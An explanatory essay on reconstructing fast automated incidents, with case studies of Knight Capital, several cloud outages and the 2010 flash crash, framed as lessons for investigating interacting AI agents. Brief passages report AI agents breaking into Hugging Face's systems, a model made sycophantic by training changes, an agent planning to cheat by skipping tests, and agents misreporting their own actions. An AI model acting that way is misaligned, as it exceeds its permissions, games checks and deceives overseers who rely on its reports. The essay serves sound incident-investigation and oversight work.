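# Why incidents that last minutes take months to explain, and what investigators of interacting AI agents would need

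## What it means to reconstruct an incident

A reconstruction is an account of what happened in an incident and why, built afterwards from records and interviews. Air accident investigators write reconstructions after crashes, financial regulators after market disruptions, and engineers after computer outages and break-ins. Automation has increased the time it takes to explain an incident relative to the length of the incident itself. A fault in trading software or in a data centre can do its damage within minutes, and investigators may then need weeks or months to work out what the machines did.

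Not every incident takes months to explain. Companies that run cloud services (computing that customers rent over the internet) often explain an outage within days. In July 2026, AI agents run by the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent account 44 days after the end of the period it mainly studied (METR, 2026). Other explanations have taken far longer, and experts still dispute some of them.

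### Sequence, mechanism, cause and responsibility

An invented example helps separate the things a reconstruction may establish. Two manufacturers each use a purchasing program to bid for the same batch of memory chips in an online auction. The first program always offers 2% more than the rival's last bid, the second always offers 3% more, and neither has a ceiling. Each pair of bids multiplies the price by 1.02 × 1.03, or 1.0506, so the price rises from $100,000 to about $720,000 after forty pairs. If a pair takes a tenth of a second, the episode lasts four seconds.

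The sequence is what happened and in what order, in this case eighty bids, each with a bidder, an amount and a time. The mechanism is how one step produced the next. Here, each program read the other's last bid and added its own percentage. A list of bids does not prove this, because two programs that both reacted to news of a chip shortage could have left a very similar list without responding to each other.

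A cause is something that made a difference to the outcome, so identifying one requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The price spiral would not have occurred without both programs. A price ceiling in either program, or a price limit on the auction site, would have stopped the climb early. By this test, both programs and the missing limits were causes, but the test does not rank them.

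Responsibility concerns who must answer for the outcome. It might fall on the engineers who left out the ceilings, the managers who approved the programs, the auction house, or nobody. Because this depends on contracts, duties and law, investigators can't determine it from the bidding records alone.

Established practice already makes some of these distinctions. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, lists finding the sequence of events and finding the root causes as separate tasks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs air accident investigations, defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and adds that identifying them does not imply fault or liability. For AI agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a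 design for preserving evidence in *HANSARD*. They distinguish what happened, what caused it and who is answerable, and argue that each question has its own standard of evidence. Mechanism should also be a separate question, because investigators can know the order of every bid without knowing whether the programs were reacting to each other.

Something like the auction happened in 2011, when a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy an out-of-print textbook on Amazon and found two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The AI Incident Database has a copy of Eisen's account. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other set its price at 127% of the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, it would take about eleven rounds to get from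 the price the laboratory first saw to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Eisen worked out the sequence and the mechanism just by watching the listings. This was an easy case, because there were only two sellers, their prices were public, and the changes were slow enough for a customer to follow. But he could not tell from the prices alone why either seller had chosen its ratio.

### How long it took, and how firm the answer is

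How long an incident takes to explain depends on what people are waiting for. The operator first wants containment, which NIST defines as preventing the expansion of an incident. Containment needs little understanding: the auction house could stop the bidding without knowing why the price was rising. A first account follows, usually a description with few conclusions. Under European air accident law, this is called a preliminary report, and its purpose is to share early data promptly. A full account sets out the mechanism and, if the evidence allows, the cause. A legal finding assigns responsibility, and it can arrive years later or never.

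A full account of an incident can come long after the first one. In the 2010 flash crash, US share prices collapsed and rebounded within minutes. Regulators published a first account 12 days later and a full one after 147 days, going by the dates in *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), a rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The investigation could be called fast or slow depending on which account is used to measure it.

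Investigation time is therefore the number of days from the end of an incident to the publication of a given account of it, and it means little unless that account is identified as the first, full or legal one. The measure is crude because it includes any delay before somebody noticed the problem, as well as the time for drafting, legal review and redaction. It is also a poor guide to effort. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident for METR spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, within an investigation time of 44 days. The advantage of using publication dates is that outsiders can check them, which they can't do for the day investigators first understood what had happened.

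A long investigation may still end without a firm answer, so duration needs a second measure beside it. A plain scale of conclusiveness has three grades:

- One agreed mechanism. The people who have examined the evidence accept the same account of how the steps produced the outcome, as with the Amazon textbook.
- Several contributing factors without weights. The investigators can list what played a part but cannot say how much each item mattered.
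- Competing accounts. Informed people look at largely the same episode and give explanations that cannot all be right. The 2010 crash is the best-known example.

The middle grade is common in AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users. OpenAI had made several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Even with full access to the model, the company could only list these changes and say that they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

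One incident can also sit at different grades for different questions. Investigators may agree completely about the sequence and still disagree about the cause.

### Machine speed

In the invented auction, eighty bids pass in four seconds. Nobody watching the screen could say afterwards which bid provoked which. In its simplest sense, machine speed means that the steps happen too fast for people to observe as they occur.

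A large number of actions can have the same effect even when they happen much more slowly. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents carried out roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That averages about one action every twelve seconds, slow enough for a person to read many of them individually. Yet OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the hack. NIST advises organisations to filter event data automatically down to a subset that people can view, because there is generally too much for them to review in full. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents that involve agents, notes that autonomy also speeds up agents' progress and makes human oversight and intervention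 harder.

For incidents at machine speed, records are nearly all the evidence an investigator has. An air crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders to examine, and often witnesses to question, but the auction leaves only what the two programs and the site recorded. The engineers can usefully explain what they meant their programs to do, but they did not see the fifty-third bid.

### Agents and the records they leave

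The two purchasing programs followed fixed rules that an engineer could read in the code. An AI agent is a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that software runs in a loop, letting it use tools and act over many steps. An agent in the auction would have no "add 3%" rule in its code. It might instead read the listing, search for recent chip prices, write notes on what the batch is worth and then place a bid.

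The scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary software that builds the model's inputs, runs its tools and stores its state. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, and the same is true of investigating one. Ezell and colleagues describe a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages. An investigator who looked only at the model might blame its judgement when the fault lay in the scaffold.

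A log is a record of events that a system writes as it runs. The auction site's log would hold bids and times, and the scaffold's log might hold each tool call and any errors. A transcript is the stored record of one agent run: inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the operator keeps it, reasoning. The transcript alone does not prove what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the test is whether a reservation exists in the database. The outcome alone is not enough either, because a good final score can conceal dangerous actions along the way, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. An investigator therefore needs both the transcript and the logs of whatever systems the agent acted on.

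The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. It is the closest thing an agent has to the readable rule in a simple bidding program, and it can be very informative. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained its plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also caution that a written chain of thought does not always match the computation that produced the action. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a project that re-creates past agent incidents under controlled conditions, goes further and sets aside agents' own accounts of their actions, because agents misreport them. A reasoning trace can suggest how an incident happened, but investigators have to check that explanation against other evidence.

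### The argument to test

We can use these concepts to say fairly precisely why some fast incidents take so long to explain, and why incidents among AI agents might be even harder to explain. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Explaining a fast incident depends on records that somebody made beforehand.
2. The explanation slows down when those records are scattered, undated or missing, when nobody can rerun the episode, and when many actors contributed to it.
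3. Groups of AI agents have all these features and add some of their own.
4. So the choices people make before an incident largely settle what anyone can explain after it.

Because machines act so quickly, recording usually has to start before an incident does. The Amazon case shows, however, that an outsider can start recording after the trouble has begun if the traces are public and the process is slow.

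The auction illustrates the premise about delay. Suppose each manufacturer keeps only its own program's log, and one clock runs a fifth of a second behind the other. Two full pairs of bids fit into that gap, so an investigator who merges the logs by timestamp will match bids to the wrong replies. The SEC reports that its staff had a similar problem on a much larger scale in 2010, when they could not accurately sequence events across their data sources.

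The evidence on rerunning incidents is encouraging. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* put five models through reconstructed incidents, and in the set that the models repeated most, they caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. The study then changed one element at a time. When each tool output was followed by a note stating the hazard and its consequence, harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. This method tests cause without needing the original run to repeat word for word. But those incidents were the ones that recurred most readily, and building any replica requires knowing the original task and environment.

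One reason to accept the premise about groups of agents is that no single party holds all the evidence. In a realistic incident, according to Sardianos and colleagues, the model provider, the maker of the scaffold, the tool provider and the organisation that deployed the agents each hold a part. Unlike the bidding programs, agents may also behave differently when given the same inputs again. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, concludes that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation of what the agent did. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2026), a process model and research agenda for investigating AI systems after incidents, cites forensic work on an autonomous agent that treats this variability as a fundamental limit on reconstruction.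 Some of the evidence may also be gone before anyone looks, because text that manipulated an agent may exist only before or during a run, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths*.

This reasoning is plausible, but much of it is based on how agents work in general or on the study of a single agent, not on records of failed investigations. The July 2026 intrusion, in which agents coordinated through a shared message board, is a real case to compare it with.

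Sardianos and colleagues put the conclusion most strongly. Under their scheme, investigators cannot obtain a grade of evidence after an incident, however diligent they are, unless the operator provided for it in advance. The scheme is a design rather than a working system, so this is a claim about what investigators ought to accept as proof. The SEC makes a more practical claim, that regulators could probably have completed their analysis much more quickly if a consolidated audit trail joining the records of all the US stock markets had existed in May 2010. Its judgement is informed, but the agency was explaining why it was adopting such a trail.

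The conclusion would be weaker if investigators with poor records often reached firm answers quickly, through replicas or interviews, because preparation would then matter less than argued here. It would also be weaker if investigators with excellent records still could not agree on a cause. Records would then be enough to establish the order of events, but finding the cause would depend on something else.

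## Faults inside one organisation: Knight Capital and cloud outages

If scattered and missing records slow explanations down, incidents should be easiest to explain when one organisation owns the code, the logs and the machines. This is true of most cloud outages, and it was true of Knight Capital's trading accident, one of the costliest on record. In each case below, the operator seems to have found the technical fault within days, but the public waited between a few hours and more than fourteen months for a full account.

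### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 its computers made trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which traces the fault back nine years.

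Knight's order router took in customers' orders ("parent" orders) and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares traded as child orders went through, and stopped sending them when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when a parent order was complete, but Knight did not retest it.

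In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes/no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July technicians installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg, without its counter, on the eighth.

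Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the people who received them generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million executions. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

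Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This makes sense if they suspected the most recent change, but it left Power Peg as the only code on those servers that would respond to the flag, so more orders triggered it and the losses grew faster.

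### What Knight knew and what the SEC added

Knight gave its first account the next day, in a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Provides Update Regarding August 1st Disruption To Routing* (2012). The firm tied the problem to its "installation of trading software", said it had removed the software, and put the loss at about $440 million. Wagner's *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) gives the final figure as $461.1 million. On the day of the statement, Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said on television that "we understand what the issues are", according to Associated Press' *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012).

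Bloomberg News made the dormant code public on 14 August, when Knight still had not explained the error in detail. It cited two people briefed on the matter, who said that the installation had reactivated an old set of software and that staff had looked through eight sets before they found the problem. These dates give a rough range for when Knight understood the fault. It knew within a day that the installation was involved, and it must have known about the dormant code within 13 days.

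The SEC published its order on 16 October 2013, 441 days after the incident. It traced the excess trades to a missing counter, whereas Bloomberg's sources had wrongly said that the old system multiplied trades by one thousand. This correction matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because the fault came from an untested change in 2005 rather than the bad setting that a wrong multiplier would suggest. The order also describes the missed server, the emails and the attempted fix that made things worse.

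Most of the SEC's order, though, concerns the legal finding that Knight breached the market access rule, rather than the technical cause. The rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past preset capital limits.

The SEC compared Knight's controls with that duty and found nothing that checked the orders leaving the router against those entering it. The account that filled with unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The main risk monitor lagged when volumes were high and depended on a person watching a screen that did not show the limits. Knight had reviewed its own compliance and concluded that it satisfied the rule, but it had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC also looked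 at an accident in October 2011, when Knight mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had fixed that problem without checking whether its controls were adequate in general.

All of this came from compliance reviews, draft procedures and a certificate signed by the chief executive, and none of it was in the trading logs. The SEC dated the breach from July 2011 at the latest, more than a year before the bad trades, so Knight would have been in breach even if the technician had remembered the eighth server.

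Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013), the press release announcing the order, describes the case as the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. The 441 days therefore include time spent negotiating a settlement that had no precedent under the rule, so they are a poor guide to how long it took to understand the technical fault.

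The mechanism is settled, but the cause is still open to argument. The SEC listed, without ranking them, several things that could have prevented the accident: a second check on the installation, a system for acting on the emails, and a retest in 2005. Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, considers the missing retest in 2005 the biggest failure and the unchecked installation in 2012 "perhaps least egregious". Someone else could reasonably put the installation first, since a second check would have taken almost no effort. More logs would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what a careful firm ought to do.

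### The race condition at AWS

Knight's fault would have appeared whenever an order with the flag reached the wrong server. A race condition is harder to catch because the fault appears only when processes running at the same time happen to take their steps in a particular order. The software can run correctly for years before it fails. A race condition started the outage of 19–20 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

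The fault was in the system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach DynamoDB, a computer first looks up the database's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. DynamoDB has many addresses because it spreads its traffic over hundreds of load balancers, machines that share out incoming requests. The list of addresses changes constantly, so software maintains it.

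AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a Planner and three Enactors. The Planner writes a stream of plans that list which load balancers to use and what share of traffic each should receive. The Enactors put these plans into effect, and run in separate locations so that the work continues if one fails. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied. The Enactor then works through the endpoints, which are the names that customers' computers look up. It must obtain a lock for each endpoint before changing it, so that two Enactors can't change the same endpoint at once.

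The AWS engineer Craig Howard later went through the failure in a conference talk, using made-up plan numbers. With two of those numbers, and with the two Enactors that mattered most labelled A and B, it went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the last plan applied, and starts work.
2. A repeatedly fails to obtain a lock because another Enactor holds it. Each time it waits before trying again, and it falls behind.
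3. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B applies plan 145 to every endpoint.
4. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than plan 145.
5. A at last obtains the lock for DynamoDB's main endpoint in the region and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. Its check would fail by now, but A made that check at the start and does not repeat it.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. But plan 110 is now the live plan, so all the endpoint's addresses disappear with it.

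Computers that looked up DynamoDB now received a valid reply with no address in it. If A had been only slightly late, its plan would have been too recent for the clean-up to delete.

Normally the next plan would soon have repaired the damage. But each update had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could go back to it. That plan no longer existed, so every later update failed and engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

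The DNS record for DynamoDB, an AWS database, went blank at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes, and customers could reach the database again by 2:40 am. But AWS dates the end of the outage to 2:20 pm, almost twelve hours later, because other services had failed as a result.

The most serious of these was EC2, which rents out virtual servers. The software that manages EC2's physical machines holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the database was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The queue was so long that requests timed out before they finished, then rejoined it, so the system made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 am engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines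 running the software, and by 5:28 am the leases were restored.

That recovery caused the next failure, because the renewed leases released a backlog of network settings and new virtual servers started without working connections for several hours. The load balancers' automatic health checks failed some of these servers and later passed them, removing healthy capacity from service in the process. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am.

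AWS could give the time of each link in this chain to the minute, because all the services involved were its own.

### What the AWS summary left unexplained

AWS published its summary on 23 October, three days after the outage. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely contrasts this with the four months AWS took after a similarly large event in 2023. Crépin-Leblond (2025) circulated the summary on a mailing list on 24 October.

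AWS attributed the race to "unusually high delays" in one Enactor but did not say what caused them. This gap was obvious to specialists, and Gergely put it first in a list of missing details. The choice of root cause depends partly on where an investigator stops asking why. Master Serverless' *It wasn't DNS after all*, another engineering newsletter, names the race condition as the root cause but adds that one could ask "why?" once more and call whatever slowed the Enactor the root cause instead.

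Howard's talk filled part of the gap. According to Kazuya's automatic transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Howard conceded that the wording about delays had been "way too ambiguous". AWS had expected failures to obtain the lock to be spread evenly among the Enactors, but one Enactor failed several times in a row and fell further behind with each wait between retries. Howard called this very unusual but did not say what caused it. It may have been bad luck. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about software failures, discussed the talk on 14 December, so the fuller account came at most 55 days after the outage.

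The talk also shows that an investigation can be hard even for an organisation that holds every record. The responsible team had hundreds of alarms going off and took fifteen minutes to find the one that pointed straight to the cause. The plans had long machine-generated identifiers that tired people struggled to tell apart. At 5:38 am, when AWS finished switching off the address automation in all its regions, the engineers knew they had a race condition but not exactly which one.

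To find out, they had to line up megabytes of logs from three systems. Engineers had added to these logs over the years for many purposes, so they were not a good audit trail. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, helped narrow the search, but the anomaly it picked out came more than half a minute after the outage began. The anomaly was an effect, and people had to work back from it to the cause.

By 22 October AWS had developed and validated a fix. Ordinary testing was little use for validating it, since a test might run a million times without producing the order of steps that caused the failure. The engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description of the states the system can be in, and had software search it for a sequence that broke the rules. The original design turned out to be sound, but small later changes had introduced the race, much as a change in 2005 had disabled the counter at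 Knight. Surfing Complexity therefore concludes that modelling the system at the design stage would not have caught the fault.

The mechanism is clear, but the list of causes is long and doesn't show how much each one contributed. Howard said that most of the Planner's plans were for routine changes that were not urgent, and that the race would never have surfaced if the Planner had produced fewer plans. Surfing Complexity points to the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback feature, all of which AWS had added to make the system more reliable.

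### Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft

Cloudflare explained its outage even faster. Its network, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, failed on 18 November 2025, and the company published its explanation that evening (Krebs on Security, 2025).

The trouble began with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. A program that used the database to build a configuration file for detecting bots began to receive duplicate entries, and the file grew. The software that read the file crashed when the file exceeded its limit of 200 entries. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, according to Cloudflare's (2025) timeline.

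Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The program rebuilt the file every five minutes, and each version was good or bad depending on which part of the database handled the query. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on entirely separate systems, also went down by coincidence. The team became confident that the file was the cause only at 13:37, about two hours after the first errors. It restored most traffic at 14:30 and every service at 17:06.

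Google explained its cloud outage of 12 June 2025 in two stages. In the first account, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* reproduces for its customers, Google blamed an invalid automated update to usage quotas and promised a detailed report within days. Willison (2025) was quoting that report by 14 June. The update had contained blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Code that Google had released earlier, but that nothing had yet triggered, could not handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly. The first account correctly identified the trigger, but only the second identified the defect that made it so destructive.

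The largest recent case is the failure of Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, on 12–13 November 2026. Email was down for almost 24 hours. By 16 November Microsoft had issued an interim report, which *Microsoft 365 outage* (Office Watch, 2026) summarises as saying that three separate problems had coincided. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the outage to a recent server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and reduced capacity due to an unrelated issue.

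The full account, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), is dated 20 November, seven days after the outage ended. It divides the causes differently, into one defect and three conditions that exposed it. The defect was in the version of Windows on certain gateway servers, and it made those servers stop responding under heavy load. The conditions were that planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft describes this combination as within normal operating limits and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

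That counterfactual is fair, but it also works in the other direction. The defect had been dormant since July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, so without the conditions there would have been no outage on 12 November either. Calling the defect the cause and the other factors conditions is a choice, though a sensible one for a company that has to decide what to repair. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, adds that the bug had been encountered before, which matters much more for assigning responsibility than for explaining the mechanism.

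The table gives investigation times for all five incidents.

| Incident | Duration | First account | Full account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | 1 day | 441 days (also the legal finding) |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | about 3 hours by Google's first estimate | under 2 days | 2 days |
| AWS, October 2025 | 14.5 hours | 3 days | 3 days, with additions within 55 |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | under 6 hours | same day | same day |
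| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | about a day | 3 days | 7 days |

Google's three hours come from thenote.app's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of the company's first summary.

### Why these accounts came quickly

The main reason is that investigators did not have to ask another company for evidence. AWS's engineers could compare logs from three systems with the source code running that day and question the people who wrote it. Cloudflare's chief executive was on the call during the outage and drafted the report at home that evening, according to Gergely in *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*. Colleagues answered the open questions in a shared document within hours. If the database, the bot detector and the network had belonged to three companies, each company's lawyers would probably have reviewed the draft.

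Operators also keep a history of changes to their systems, which gives investigators a short list of possible causes. At Cloudflare, the change that caused the outage was made 23 minutes before the first errors. But checking recent changes works well only if the fault is new. Knight's staff appear to have followed the same reasoning when they removed the latest code, which was fine. At AWS, the race condition was already in the system before the night of the outage.

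Faults are also easier to explain when engineers can make them come and go. Cloudflare tried an earlier version of the file, saw the software recover, and then sent that version to the whole network. The repair was also a counterfactual test of whether the file had caused the failure. Google's fault was easy to reproduce, because code that cannot handle a blank field fails every time it processes one. AWS could not count on its fault reappearing, so it had to use a formal model instead of a rerun.

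These three advantages explain how quickly the operators understood their faults, but not how quickly they published an account of them. Knight owned its code, logs and machines just as AWS did, and its fault was arguably simpler. Yet the public waited 441 days for a full account from anyone, compared with three days for AWS.

The most likely explanation is that the two companies had different incentives to explain their failures publicly. A cloud provider's customers can leave, and after an outage they want to know whether it will happen again. AWS's policy is to publish a summary after any failure with broad and significant customer impact, though this policy is voluntary. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days, and its quarterly filing of 9 August, in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), warned investors of possible shareholder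 lawsuits and regulatory investigations. A firm in that position has little to gain from publishing a detailed account of its mistakes.

Incentives may also explain some of the variation at a single company. AWS took four months to produce its summary in 2023 and three days in 2025, and it seems unlikely that the earlier fault was so much harder to understand that this explains the whole difference.

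### Reports that operators write about themselves

One objection to these quick accounts is that the operators wrote them. They chose which incidents to report on, where each account began and ended, and which questions to answer. Outsiders could seldom check the accounts.

Under its policy, AWS judges what counts as broad and significant. Its public list has 18 summaries since April 2011, a little more than one a year. AWS also chose the end point of the October outage. It gives 2:20 pm on 20 October, but reports in the same summary that some customers of Redshift, its data analysis service, did not get their systems back until 4:05 am the next day. AWS disclosed that it had no procedure for the collapse of the EC2 leases but did not explain why it had none.

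Readers outside the company can spot gaps like these but cannot fill them. After an earlier failure in the same region, Last Week in AWS was "unconvinced" that AWS had truly understood what went wrong, and noted that services named in the write-up had shown as healthy on the status page throughout. Independent monitoring goes only a little further. ThousandEyes (2025), which tracks internet performance, could see that Cloudflare was returning server errors and that network connections were working, but it relied on Cloudflare's own review for the cause.

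Even a very open post-mortem can be published without anyone having made its figures agree, which an outside examiner would notice. Cloudflare says that its bot detector normally used about 60 entries, that the faulty file had doubled in size, and that the software crashed because the file had more than 200 entries. Doubling 60 gives only 120. Elsewhere the report describes the increase as "more than doubling", so the figures may be consistent, but the file would have had to more than triple. The discrepancy casts little doubt on Cloudflare's explanation of the crash, since restoring the old file fixed the problem.

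Knight is the best test of the objection because both the firm and an outside investigator described the same event. Knight's statement of 2 August 2012 described the installation accurately and gave a nearly correct figure for the loss. It did not mention the 97 emails, the attempted fix that made matters worse or the missing controls. Knight may not have pieced all of that together in a day, but these were also the facts most damaging to the firm. Knight stressed that the errors had not harmed its clients. The SEC examined the rest of the market and found that Knight's orders had moved share prices, giving some other traders worse prices and others better ones.

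The cloud companies have been far more forthcoming. Google admitted that its code lacked basic error handling, and Cloudflare described its own wrong diagnosis. Engineers at other companies read these reports closely, so an evasive one does some damage to the company's reputation. That pressure affected AWS, where conversations with customers persuaded Howard that the original wording was too vague. But such pressure works best on technical questions that other engineers think to ask. Customers are much less likely to find out about an ignored warning or a budget cut if the operator leaves it out.

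An outside investigation also has limits. The SEC wrote its findings into a settlement that Knight had offered, and no court tested them. The SEC's independence shows mainly in the questions it asked. AWS, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft all explained how their systems had failed and what they would change. The SEC concluded that Knight had been breaking the rules for a year before anything went wrong, and none of these four companies was likely to conclude that about itself.

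## The 2010 flash crash: a detailed record and a disputed cause

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 occurred in a market that nobody owned, whereas Knight Capital and the cloud companies each owned the system that failed. Thousands of accounts had sent orders to many competing exchanges. But regulators could demand records from all of them, and researchers later examined some of those records millisecond by millisecond. The researchers agree on most of what happened but disagree about what caused it.

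An order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell something at each price. A market has liquidity when people can trade without moving the price much, which usually means that the book contains many offers. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and in May 2010 one contract was worth about $55,000. A high-frequency trader is a firm whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and seldom hold much for long.

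### The afternoon of 6 May

The SEC, which oversees shares, investigated the crash jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their full report, which times the main events to the second.

The day began with bad news about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm in New York, the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%. The buy offers waiting in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion, so more than half of the liquidity on the buying side had gone before the crash began. Events then moved quickly:

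- **2:32.** A mutual fund company starts a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** The E-mini falls about 3% in four minutes. SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share, falls by about the same amount.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** The E-mini falls another 1.7%. Only about $58 million of buy offers remain, less than 1% of the morning's level.
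- **2:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the CME pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumes, the price steadies and then climbs.
- **2:51.** The sell program finishes.
- **3:00.** Most shares are back near their earlier prices.

Some individual shares kept collapsing after the E-mini had begun to recover. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Prices as absurd as one cent came from "stub quotes". Market makers, the firms that stand ready to trade with others, had to quote both buying and selling prices at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could meet this duty with a placeholder, such as an offer to buy at one cent. When the genuine offers ran out, orders to sell at any price were matched with the placeholders.

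Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled them after the market closed.

### How the investigation proceeded

| Event | Date | Days after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC chairman describes a large seller to Congress | 11 May 2010 | 5 |
| Preliminary report (first account) | 18 May 2010 | 12 |
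| SEC approves circuit breakers for single stocks | 10 June 2010 | 35 |
| Full report (full account) | 30 September 2010 | 147 |
| Advisory committee's recommendations | 18 February 2011 | 288 |
| US authorities unseal charges against Navinder Sarao | 21 April 2015 | 1,811 |

The report dates come from an official CFTC list, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. But according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010), the agencies released the full report on 1 October, which would be 148 days after the crash.

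Investigators found the large seller within five days. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) repeats testimony from 11 May that one trader entered the E-mini market at about 2:32 and finished by about 2:51. The trader only sold, and accounted for about 9% of the volume in that time. The agencies did not name the firm because the law generally forbids the CFTC to reveal more about a futures trader. Press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, and Aldrich and colleagues also name it.

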